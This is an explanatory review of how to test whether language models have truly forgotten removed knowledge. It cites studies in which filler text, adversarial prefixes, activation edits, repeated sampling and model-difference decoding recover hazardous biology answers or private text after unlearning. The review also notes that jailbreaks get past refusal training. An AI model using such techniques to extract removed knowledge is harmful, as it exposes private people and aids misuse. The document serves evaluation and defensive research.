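# Resistance to adversarial elicitation as a test of knowledge removal in language models

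## What it means to test forgetting under attack

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses a chosen part of what it learned, such as one person's private details, the text of a novel or how to make a biological weapon. The usual test is to ask the model about that material and count the correct answers.

That check can mislead badly. Zephyr-7B, a small open language model from 2023, correctly answers 66.5% of a set of four-option questions about hazardous biology. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested a copy treated with an unlearning method called ELM. It scored about 30%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. When they added irrelevant Hindi filler text before each unchanged question, the score rose to 57.3%, recovering about three quarters of the accuracy lost to ELM.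 The filler contained no biology, so the answers came from the model.

The base model is the model before any treatment meant to remove knowledge, and the unlearned model is the result of that treatment. Elicitation is getting a model to reveal knowledge it still holds, and an attack is any deliberate way of doing this, simple or sophisticated.

### Retraining, and what stands in for it

One way to be sure that a model lacks some material is to retrain it from scratch without that material. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (*Negative Preference Optimization*, 2024) call this the best approach by definition, since the aim is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. Hardly anyone can afford it. Eldan and Russinovich (*Who's Harry Potter?*, 2023) put the original training of Llama-2-7B, a small model, at more than 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of running one graphics chip), compared with about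 one GPU-hour for their unlearning method. A single training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, 2026). Retraining also requires the full training data, which outside auditors generally cannot get (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, 2025).

Developers therefore alter the finished model and hope the result is close to what retraining would have produced. An auditor usually has no retrained model to compare it with, and must look for a never-trained control, which is a comparable model that never saw the target knowledge.

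Two collections of material steer the process. The forget set is what the model should lose and the retain set is what it should keep. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the usual training objective as a forget loss plus λ times a retain loss, where a loss is a number that training tries to make small and λ sets how much weight the retain set gets. On paper the retain set is all the rest of the training data. In practice it is a sample, and the choice of sample matters. Diamant and colleagues gave an unlearned Zephyr-7B the general exam MMLU, which spans 57 subjects, and its score barely moved, from 58.7% to 57.6%. On safe questions close to the forbidden biology it fell from 98% to 47%. (That second test has only 100 questions, which a language model wrote, and no human expert checked the biology ones.)

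A forget set is also a list of particular sentences, but the goal is to remove a fact. *GONE* (2026), a benchmark built from public databases of facts, gives the example of Einstein's Nobel Prize. A model that has lost this fact should fail whether someone asks which prize Einstein won, what award he received, or which physicist behind relativity won a Nobel.

### Refusing and not knowing

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training does not remove the dangerous knowledge. People get past it with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer anyway. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for unlearning because even if a jailbreak succeeds against a properly unlearned model, there should be no dangerous knowledge left to extract.

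In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between deletion methods, which change the model itself, and refusal methods, which typically leave it unchanged and add a detector or an instruction to catch forbidden requests. Any request that gets past a refusal method can therefore draw on all of the original knowledge. Yang and colleagues also criticize deletion methods, because most only lower the probability of particular answers, which is not the same as removing the knowledge behind them. ELM changes the model's weights, so it should count as a deletion method, but the Hindi filler still undid most of its effect.

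In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) ask how an auditor could tell whether information about a person is gone if the model always declines to discuss that person. Asking again in the same way will not settle this, because a model that has lost the information and one that is withholding it look the same from outside when they decline.

### Tokens, probabilities and activations

Most unlearning methods, and several attacks, work below the level of text, so a few terms from inside the model are necessary.

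A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A token v with logit z(v) has probability e^z(v) divided by the sum of e^z(u) over all tokens u. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

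Eldan and Russinovich tracked token probabilities while making a model forget the Harry Potter books. After the words "Harry Potter studies", the base model gave "magic" a probability of 22%. After 120 steps of unlearning, that probability was zero to four decimal places, and the generic word "the" had 57%. Token probabilities matter to an auditor because a right answer can stop being the most likely one but remain nearly as likely, and someone reading only the text wouldn't notice.

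A language model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training, which then stay fixed. The model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer computes a result from a token's list and adds it back to the list, and the running total is called the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the layers compute, and they differ from prompt to prompt. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can sometimes recover the right answer from them when the model does not print it.

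### How unlearning methods work

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make forget-set text less probable rather than more probable. It has no built-in stopping point, and Zhang and colleagues found that models soon produce gibberish, which is why many versions add ordinary training on the retain set.

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) repairs gradient ascent by multiplying each step by a weight, 2p^β/(p^β + q^β), where p is the unlearned model's probability for the unwanted answer, q is the base model's and β is a constant. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes less likely, which makes later steps smaller. Fan and colleagues found that NPO applied too much of the unlearning to answers the base model had only weakly memorized, so their variant, *SimNPO*, drops the comparison with the base model and corrects for answer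 length.

To train a model towards "I don't know", Maini and colleagues replaced each forget-set answer with one of 100 ways of expressing ignorance. They also kept training on the retain set so that the model would not claim ignorance about everything.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains a model on its activations rather than its answers, so that forget-set text produces scrambled activations in the middle of the network. Other text is meant to produce roughly the same activations as before.

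Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) introduced *Erasure of Language Memory* (ELM), the method in the opening case, in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*. They compare the probabilities that the base model gives to a text when told that an expert wrote it and when told that a novice did, then train the model to write like the novice on the erased subject. They reported strong robustness to automated prompt search and other attacks, but plain filler text still elicited the erased knowledge.

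### Three test beds

Much of the evidence on attacks comes from one model and two benchmarks. The benchmarks differ in where the knowledge came from and in what counts as a right answer.

**WHP**, short for "Who's Harry Potter", is the model that Eldan and Russinovich made from a Llama-2 chat model. They collected about 1,500 expressions specific to the books, chose generic replacements ("Skyball" for Quidditch), and trained the model to continue the original text as if it were the generic version. When asked for Harry's two best friends, the original model named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, while the new one named a talking cat and a dragon. Eldan and Russinovich also gave the model 300 prompts and had GPT-4 rate how much familiarity with the books each continuation showed. This "Familiarity" score fell from 0.290 to 0.007.

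The result depends on what counts as a right answer. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) also measured a 77% drop in Familiarity. But on trivia questions, WHP did about as well as the base model, and slightly better on short answers. They argue persuasively that Familiarity rewards Potter-specific vocabulary, which the method trains a model to avoid.

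TOFU uses invented data to avoid the complications of real training data. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because a correct answer can be worded in different ways, Maini and colleagues measure overlap with the reference answer, the probability of that answer, and a truth ratio. The truth ratio is the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a reworded true one, and all probabilities are adjusted for length. A ratio well below 1 means that the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones on average.

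Because the facts in TOFU are planted, an unlearned model can be compared with a control copy trained only on the remaining authors. A statistical test compares the two models' truth ratios, and a p-value above 0.05 means that the test cannot tell them apart. On the smallest forget set, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried exceeded that threshold. A method that did might still be less effective on facts learned throughout a model's original training, since facts learned in a short period of extra training may be easier to remove.

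**WMDP**, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge of that second kind. *ICCU* (2026) lists 3,668 questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The early version that Li and colleagues described had 4,157. The questions are proxies that cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, so that the benchmark can be public without serving as a manual. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks what a weapon-maker would need, but they do not take a high score as proof that the model is dangerous.

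Many of the multiple-choice questions look dull, such as one quoted in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) about whether a study of chronic kidney disease used pigs, goats, rats or mice. An auditor can treat either the most probable letter or the most probable answer text as the model's answer, and the choice can change the result of an attack.

Random guessing on four-option questions gives an average score of 25%. On a test of 1,273 questions, about 95% of random guessers would score within about 2.4 points of that average. ELM's 30% is therefore close to chance but above this range. A score far below 25% would also be suspicious, because a model can consistently avoid right answers only if something in it distinguishes them from wrong ones.

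Two methods can get the same score for different reasons. In tests by Jang and colleagues, RMU and ELM both scored near 30%. About 90% of ELM's answers were a readable A, B, C or D, compared with only 40% of RMU's. About 40% of RMU's readable answers were right. The remaining 60% of its output, mostly unusable text, was given the 25% expected from guessing. Jang and colleagues then scored the models by the probabilities of the four letters instead of the text they wrote. Across the methods, this gave much the same accuracy as scoring the text, which counts against the idea that bad formatting was concealing correct answers.

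### The criterion, and who wants it met

An unlearned model passes the test if no attack in a stated class recovers the target knowledge from it more often than from a control model never trained on that knowledge. Lynch and colleagues similarly want the loss of knowledge to be "resistant to extraction by an adversary". Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, add that the loss should be permanent.

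Testing under attack is much harder to pass than direct questioning, and it ranks unlearning methods differently. Diamant and colleagues applied several methods to Llama-3-8B, which originally scored 69.1% on WMDP biology. On direct questions, the model scored 25.0% after RMU and 26.1% after SimNPO. Under the strongest jailbreak they tried on each, it scored 28.1% after RMU and 60.1% after SimNPO. However, RMU also lowered the model's MMLU score from 60% to 40% in this experiment, so some of what looks like robust forgetting may be general damage.

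Companies that serve models over the internet want their models to meet the criterion to limit misuse. Users can see text and perhaps probabilities but not the weights, so these companies worry most about attacks through the prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that such a company could serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the base model for approved users such as virologists.

People whose personal data ended up in a model also have a legal interest. Zhang and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act, which let people demand deletion. Maini and colleagues give the example of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article. It may not be enough for a model to give no information when prompted with that person's name. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) used unlearning methods to make models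 forget real people, then described those people to the models without naming them. For well-known people, models that produce step-by-step reasoning wrote out the supposedly forgotten name in over 74% of cases.

Publishers of open weights face the most demanding version of this test, since anyone can download the model, read its activations and retrain it. Eldan and Russinovich released WHP openly and invited people to attack it, because they saw checking for forgetting as adversarial work, like jailbreaking. In *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), the unlearned model first answered Sarah and Tom when asked for Harry's two best friends. The attackers then altered the lists of numbers that represent the input inside the model, which requires access to the weights, and the answer became Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger.

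## Stating the standard: average leakage or the worst case

An auditor who judges WHP by its typical answers would conclude that the names of Harry's two best friends have been removed from the model, while one who judges it by the most revealing answer anyone can get would conclude that they haven't.

Both auditors need a way to score a single answer. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) uses a leakage function, ℓ(y, a), which compares the model's answer y with the hidden answer a and returns a number from 0 (nothing revealed) to 1 (everything revealed). An answer counts as a leak if its score reaches a threshold δ. For open questions, a second language model assigns the score. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability that the unlearned model gives to the correct letter.

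### Two definitions

Suppose the forget set has n questions, q₁ to qₙ, with hidden answers a₁ to aₙ. Average leakage is

(1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(yᵢ, aᵢ)],

where yᵢ is the model's answer to question qᵢ as written, and E is the mean over the random choices a model makes as it generates text. Ordinary accuracy on WMDP is a score of this kind, with ℓ equal to 1 for the right letter and 0 for any other.

Worst-case leakage lets an attacker intervene first. Call an attack A any procedure that takes the model M and a question and comes back with an answer. The auditor names a class of attacks, such as all rewordings of the question, and a budget, such as 100 tries per question. Worst-case leakage is then

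max over A of (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(M, qᵢ), aᵢ)],

where the maximum covers every attack in the class that stays within the budget. A model achieves worst-case forgetting if this maximum is no higher than the same maximum for a never-trained control. Without a class and a budget the claim has no definite meaning. "Nobody can extract it by rewording the question 100 times" is something another auditor can check, and "nobody can extract it" is not.

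Rybak and colleagues write their objective in nearly this form, but their class includes every possible prompt. In practice, they search at most 4,220 prompts per question.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider unlearning to have failed if there is "at least one way of recovering significant accuracy". They allow a wide range of attacks, including ones that alter the activations or even retrain the weights, as long as the training data has little or nothing to do with the target knowledge. That condition excludes attacks that could simply teach the model the answers. The paper sets no numerical threshold for "significant", so an auditor who adopts the criterion should choose one before testing starts.

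### Choices hidden in "worst case"

The formula above uses the single attack with the highest average score across all the questions. An auditor could instead pick the best attack for each question and then average the scores, which moves the maximum inside the sum. The result is always at least as high. If one rewording recovers only the answer to the first of two questions and another recovers only the answer to the second, the best single attack scores 50%, while choosing the best attack for each question gives 100%.

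Łucki and colleagues looked for universal attacks, strings tuned on six questions and then placed in front of all the others. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) instead took the maximum over many prompts for each question. It used 15 paraphrases of each question, both alone and preceded by three unrelated questions and answers, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. Compared with asking once, this raised the measured accuracy of unlearned models by up to 43%. It also raised the base model's accuracy by 31%, so a good part of the increase comes from giving a model many chances to answer, which helps any model.

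Universal attacks are more worrying for a company that serves a model to the public, because one person can find the string and thousands can reuse it. A per-question maximum is a more sensitive test of whether any knowledge remains. Both measures still average over questions. If the forget set is one person's medical history, a single leaked diagnosis among 400 questions may be a failure, so the auditor should also report the maximum over questions.

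Extra attempts also reward guessing. Someone who guesses at random ten times on a four-option question, and gets credit if any guess is right, succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. Singh and colleagues therefore avoided multiple choice and wrote open-ended questions with specific dates, names or places as answers, covering obscure history such as the Cod Wars. They criticize TOFU for including many yes-or-no questions.

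The standard also depends on how much of an answer counts as a leak. The judge in *REBEL* gave about 0.8 to ambiguous answers that contained traces of the hidden answer, and did not class them as leaks. It gave 0.95 or more to exact answers and detailed paraphrases. A strict threshold suits a password, since most of the characters may be useless without the rest, but it is less suitable for a laboratory procedure, since half of one could still help somebody.

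Simple measures of word overlap can also fail in the other direction. One TOFU question asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date. The correct answer is Moshe Ben-David. A model never trained on the author answered with a full sentence naming Amos Golan. That sentence matches nearly all of the reference sentence except the name, the only part that matters.

### Asking more than once

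In ordinary use, a language model picks each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. Most benchmarks use greedy decoding instead, which always takes the most probable token. This makes results easy to reproduce, but a hidden answer that is only the second most likely will never appear.

If the hidden answer has a 2% chance of appearing on each independent try, the probability that it appears at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. An attacker has about an even chance of seeing it within 35 tries.

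Average leakage does not reveal this danger. Two models might each leak 2% of the time, averaged over 100 questions. If the first has a 2% chance of leaking the answer each time it is asked any of the questions, an attacker who asks each one 100 times will get about 87 of the answers. If the second always leaks two answers and never leaks the other 98, the attacker will get only those two, however often they ask.

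Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, built a measure around repeated asking. Leak@k is the expected value of the highest leakage score among k answers to the same question, E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]. To estimate it they draw n answers, with n larger than k, and count the number c that leak. The chance that a random selection of k answers includes at least one leak is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

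where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 4 of 200 answers leak, Leak@10 is about 19%. Drawing just ten answers and keeping the highest score would also be right on average, but it would vary more from one run to the next.

They applied this to TOFU with a small Llama model and drew 200 answers per question. A separate language model checked whether each answer implied the true one. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE-GradDiff uses their own procedure, which samples from the model during unlearning and adds any answers that leak to the forget set.

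| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 32 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 |
| Never-trained control | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |

The last row shows that Reisizadeh and colleagues go too far when they conclude from results like these that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. The control never saw the 20 authors, and it still reaches 0.622 after 128 answers, presumably by luck. Only the gap between NPO and the control, about 0.12, is evidence that NPO left knowledge behind, and BLUR-NPO scores below the control at every k. A test on news articles gives another example of such luck. A model retrained without an article on bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, was asked which number would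 replace 666, and it gave the right answer, 669, at least once in 64 tries.

The NPO row also shows that some questions leak readily while others hardly leak at all. If every question leaked with probability 0.206 per try, eight tries would expose about 84% of them, but the measured figure is 48%.

Reisizadeh and colleagues found that once a model produces the first token of a hidden answer, it tends to give the rest with high confidence. One unlikely token can be enough to leak the answer, so leakage depends heavily on the settings that control randomness. The main one is top-p, which restricts the model to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. On TOFU, leakage barely rose with more tries when p was 0.2, but it rose clearly when p was 1, even at a low temperature (higher temperatures make the token probabilities more even). A company that fixes a low p on its own servers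 blocks much of this attack, but anyone who downloads the weights can choose any p.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, take a more cautious approach and set an upper limit on the probability that the next answer leaks. They sample n answers, count the leaks and calculate the limit at a chosen confidence level with the standard Clopper–Pearson method. If none of the n answers leaks, the limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After a hundred clean answers, the leak rate could still be about 3%, and at that rate another hundred tries would produce at least one leak about 95% of the time. A thousand clean answers lower the limit to 0.3%, at which a hundred tries would still produce at least one leak about a quarter of the time.

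For partial leaks, the upper bound on the chance that an answer reveals more than a given share of the information is the observed frequency plus √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), where n is the number of answers and α is the accepted chance of error. With 1,024 answers and α at 5%, the added term is 3.8 percentage points.

Under greedy decoding, WHP appeared to have forgotten everything on a set of Harry Potter questions. When Scholten and colleagues sampled from the model, they found leaks, and the upper limit on the leak rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions. Those questions may have leaked less often than that, because the limit depends on the number of samples as well as the number of leaks. Even 28 samples with no leaks would give a limit just above 10%.

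Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this work measures the average leakage of single answers and ignores an attacker who keeps asking. The objection applies to some of its scores but not to its limit, because a limit of m per answer implies a limit of 1 − (1 − m)^k for k answers. Their *Leak@k* tests are more damaging. Scholten and colleagues had reported that making the model less random on forget-set questions reduced leakage, but in these tests NPO with that fix scored 0.764 after 128 answers, slightly worse than NPO without it.

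All of these measures depend on an auditor who already knows the right answer and can spot it among 128 candidates, which an attacker often can't do. Someone looking for a password can try each candidate, but someone looking for a stranger's date of birth may have no way to tell the right answer from the 127 wrong ones. Repeated sampling is therefore better evidence of what a model still holds than of how much harm it can do.

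### Matching a retrained model

Before unlearning research turned mainly to language models, researchers judged a method by how closely it matched retraining. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) propose reserving the word "unlearning" for this goal and calling other approaches suppression, editing or refusal.

Training involves randomness, so running it twice on the same data gives slightly different weights. The comparison is therefore between two probability distributions, one over the models that retraining might produce and one over the models that unlearning might produce. Exact unlearning means that the two are identical. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual relaxation, (ε, δ)-unlearning. For every set R of possible models,

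Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. (This δ is a small allowance for exceptions and has nothing to do with the leakage threshold.) With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

*Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) uses the term "worst-case" for a method that satisfies such a condition for every training set and every forget set of a given size. This worst case is over data, but the condition also covers prompts. If R is the set of models on which some attack succeeds, the condition implies that the attack's probability of success on the unlearned model is at most e^ε times its probability of success on a retrained one, plus δ. This bound holds for every attack that uses only the unlearned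 model, however large the attack's budget. Scholten and colleagues point out that methods with such guarantees require changes to the original training, which makes them impractical for existing language models.

Researchers can measure only a weaker standard. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) define the distance between two models as the average squared difference between their predictions on a set of test inputs. This average can be small even if the models behave very differently on a few inputs. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) proves a similar result for simple linear networks, where two models can be arbitrarily close in their weights and test error but arbitrarily far apart in how well they resist attack.

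Yu and colleagues also doubt that the target makes sense for many current methods. They trained models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then used the same procedure to unlearn one of them. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the unwanted responses by 14.9 when that dataset had come first in training, but by only 2.9 when it had come last. For a simplified linear model, they prove that such differences grow exponentially as unlearning continues, so two models with different histories cannot both match a single retrained model. The result applies only to methods that use the forget set alone, and many methods also train on a retain set. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) had earlier questioned whether "trained without this example" is well defined, since training on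 other examples can lead to the same weights.

Even where retraining is possible, a model can match the retrained one and still leak. If the fact also appears elsewhere in the training data, the retrained model will still contain it, and a model that matches it should too. Triantafillou and colleagues call the removal of particular examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept, which means matching a model trained without any example of that concept. Removing knowledge of a pathogen requires unlearning, but someone who wants their own blog posts removed may be entitled only to untraining.

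The reverse also happens. RULE-GradDiff hardly ever gives a right answer in 128 tries, while a model never trained on the authors does so on 62% of the questions. This is an excellent result for preventing disclosure but a poor match to retraining. Yoon and colleagues give a case where the difference matters legally. A company trains a model on mathematical reasoning that it had no right to use, then makes the model refuse the original problems. The model no longer leaks the material, but it keeps the skill it gained from training on it.

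Maximum leakage across attacks is the right measure for an audit of hazardous or private knowledge, because disclosure is what matters there. Retraining still provides the baseline, as the control does in the *Leak@k* table.

### The case for and against the worst case

TOFU, WMDP and similar benchmarks use fixed prompts, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out, whereas an attacker who knows which unlearning method a developer used can search for the conditions under which it fails. An average over fixed prompts measures how much leaks to people who aren't trying to extract the knowledge.

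One leak can also do all the damage. Scholten and colleagues observe that revealing a social security number in a small fraction of answers may be as bad as revealing it in most of them. Singh and colleagues argue for a worst-case standard because they read data-protection law as requiring that nobody can recover the information at all. For knowledge that the model should keep, they use averages, which seems right because a user with an ordinary question about the Cod Wars cares how the model usually does.

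The main argument against the worst-case standard is that no model could meet it if it were taken literally. One possible prompt contains the answer and asks the model to repeat it, and even a model that never saw the fact would do so. The objective in *REBEL* has this flaw as written, because it takes the maximum over every prompt. The remedy is to consider only attacks that do not supply the answer, as Łucki and colleagues do for retraining. Excluding prompts is easy when they state the answer but much harder when they only hint at it.

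The maximum leakage also depends on how hard the auditor tried. Adding attacks can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a model tested with 20 attacks may look worse than one tested with three, even if it retains less of the knowledge. Two removal methods are comparable only if they are tested with the same attacks and budget.

Finally, a broken model does well on a worst-case test. When Reisizadeh and colleagues tested an NPO model on WMDP, its accuracy stayed at 26% no matter how many answers they sampled. They then added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", and the model chose it more than 90% of the time. It produced gibberish when asked to write freely. Low worst-case leakage is therefore worth reporting only alongside a measure of what the model can still do.

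Yoon and colleagues consider a milder objection, that it may be enough for a model not to answer when people ask. They accept this where the only aim is to control what users see. But some people ask cleverly, so even this aim requires measuring the maximum leakage over some class of prompts.

### What a failed attack can show

Any single attack in the class gives a lower bound on worst-case leakage. If it recovers 40% of the answers, the maximum is at least 40%, whatever later tests find. One successful attack therefore refutes a claim of forgetting, provided that the test did not itself supply the information. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* raises this concern. If an attack recovers nothing, the lower bound is zero, which holds for any model.

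Rybak and colleagues tested a TOFU model whose developers had trained it to prefer "I don't know" to the true answers. It leaked on none of 400 questions when asked each one once. With 1,000 tries per question, the leak rate reached 4.75%, and a search for better prompts then raised it to 22%. The 1,000-try test measured only what repeated sampling could extract, so it was not enough to show that the model was fairly secure.

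The statistical limits have the same restriction. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold for fixed inputs, so a limit of 0.3% for one wording of a question does not apply to another wording. Similarly, the failure of one version of an attack does not show that related versions will fail. Łucki and colleagues got results with a modified form of an automated attack that earlier testers had found ineffective.

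A failed attack is still informative if it could have succeeded. An auditor can check this by running the attack on a model known to have the knowledge but not to give it readily, such as one trained only to refuse. If the attack extracts the answers from that model but not from the unlearned one, the failure is evidence about the unlearned model. If it fails on both, the attack may just be weak. Variety matters too, since 20 paraphrases may all fail for the same reason, and together they might provide little more evidence than the first one alone.

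## Deciding what the attacker may see and change

What the attacker may see and change determines which attacks an audit can include, and this choice can reverse the audit's conclusion. Łucki and colleagues tried several attacks on three copies of Zephyr-7B: one treated with RMU, one treated with NPO, and one trained only to refuse questions on the same hazardous topics, using a standard method called DPO. The base model scores 64.4% on WMDP biology.

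| Attack | Access it needs | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain questions) | Token probabilities | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from the middle layers | Reading activations | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Adding a prefix found by automated search | Weights to find it, text to use it | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting selected weights | Full weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
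| Removing one direction per layer from the activations | Changing activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

An auditor who could only read activations would rank RMU first, but one who could also change them would rank it last, because changing the activations restored all of the lost accuracy.

Łucki and colleagues needed the weights to find the prefix, but once such a string is found, anyone who can type into the same model can use it. An audit plan should therefore give two access levels for each attack, one for preparing it and one for carrying it out.

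### The scale of access

| Access level | What the attacker can do | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send prompts and read the answers | Chat product with tight usage limits |
| Many samples | Ask the same thing hundreds of times, sometimes with a choice of randomness settings | Chat product with loose limits; programming interface |
| Token probabilities | See how likely the model was to write other tokens | Programming interface that returns them |
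| Fine-tuning service | Submit training examples, then question the retrained model | Programming interface with paid fine-tuning |
| Reading activations | Record the numbers inside the model as it works | Open weights; special arrangement for an auditor |
| Changing activations | Overwrite those numbers while the model is answering | Open weights; special arrangement for an auditor |
| Full weights | Edit, delete or retrain any part of the model | Open weights; a stolen or leaked model |

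Each level mostly includes the ones above it. The fine-tuning service is the exception, because its customers change the weights without seeing them, and an auditor allowed to read activations may not be allowed to train the model. Few companies offer access to activations separately from the weights, so the distinction between reading a model's internals and changing them matters mainly to auditors negotiating for access.

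More access can reduce the number of queries an attack needs, as well as make the attack stronger. An attacker who sees only text may have to ask dozens of times before an unlikely answer appears, while one who sees the probabilities may find the answer's first token on the first try, if the interface lists tokens that unlikely.

### What else the attacker holds

The scale covers only access to the unlearned model. An attacker may also know which unlearning method the developer used, know part of the missing text, or have the base model.

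Most unlearning methods are public, so an auditor should assume that the attacker knows the method. Łucki and colleagues knew that RMU scrambles activations once hazardous content appears, so they placed their adversarial string before the question rather than after it.

The base model is often public too, as it was for WHP. An attacker who has it can ask it for hazardous knowledge directly and has no reason to attack the unlearned model. An auditor can still compare the two models to learn what the unlearning changed and how to reverse it. The attack that restored RMU's accuracy came from such a comparison. Keeping the base model secret gives limited protection once the unlearned weights are public, because fine-tuning can produce an equivalent, as Łucki and colleagues point out.

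Comparing the models from before and after deletion can expose private text, even when the developer has retrained without the data. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard* (later retitled *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*), fine-tuned small models on a dataset, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point with a tenth of the data left out. Their attacker knows the beginning of each deleted passage, typically half a sentence, and has either the weights or the token probabilities of both models. Anyone who downloaded an open model before its update, or saved probabilities from an earlier extraction attempt, would be in this position.

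The attack writes the rest of the passage one token at a time. If the base model gives a token probability b and the retrained model gives it u, the token's score is

log u + w(log b − log u),

where w is greater than 1. The score favours tokens that became less likely when the data went away. Suppose that the base model gives "asthma" 30% and "pain" 35%, while the retrained model gives them 5% and 40%. The base model alone would write "pain". With w at 2 the score is the logarithm of b²/u, which is 1.8 for "asthma" and about 0.31 for "pain", so the attacker writes "asthma". A filter removes tokens that the base model considers very unlikely, because otherwise the text becomes incoherent.

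On news articles, the retrained version of Phi-1.5, a small model, completed 0.4% of the deleted passages exactly. The base model completed 10.1%, and the two together completed 22.4%. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 1.3%, 38.4% and 43.8%, so using both versions added much less to what the base model completed alone. On invented patient notes, where the attacker might know a name and date of birth, the figures were 0%, 14% and 21%.

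Wu and colleagues conclude that exact unlearning can increase leakage. This is true when the attacker already has the base model and can compare it with the retrained one. The retrained model leaked almost nothing on its own, so the result isn't evidence that it kept anything. The formal guarantees for unlearning cover only attacks that use the unlearned model alone, so they don't apply to this attack. An auditor should report the leakage as a risk of releasing both versions, separately from the verdict on removal.

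Methods that alter a finished model leave clearer traces. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that needs no part of the unlearned text. Unlearning tends to change a token's input embedding only if the token appears in the text used for unlearning, so an attacker can compare the weights of the base and unlearned models to get a short list of tokens. The attacker then builds sentences from these tokens, looking for text that is likely under the base model and much less likely under the unlearned one.

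On Llama-2-7B, the attack rebuilt between 90% and 96% of the forgotten TOFU samples word for word when eight were forgotten at a time, depending on the unlearning method, and more than 70% when 128 were. The attack also works without the weights, though less well. On news text and a smaller model, the share rebuilt exactly fell from 76% to 55% when the attacker had only token probabilities from both versions of the model. Exact retraining made the attack far less effective. The models had been fine-tuned on the text for several passes, and the results depend heavily on the number of passes. With access to the weights, the share of news text rebuilt exactly fell from 84% at the most intensive setting to 51% with two fewer passes.

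Even an attacker with text-only access and no base model can sometimes learn what a developer removed, though not the answers. The attack in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) starts from questions that the model should still answer. It extracts the names and question patterns, recombines them, and looks for combinations that the model refuses. It uses each refusal to focus later queries on the names and patterns that look most suspicious.

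When a model had forgotten one entity (or, in one dataset, one pair of entities), the search identified it in every run, across three datasets, three models and three unlearning methods. On TOFU, this took 5,000 queries out of about 804,000 possible combinations. The search also reconstructed between 86% and 95% of the forgotten questions on average, but roughly a third or more of the questions it proposed were not in the forget set. With two forgotten entities, it sometimes got the number of entities wrong. The search depends on the forgotten entities appearing in the retained questions and on the model refusing in a recognizable way.

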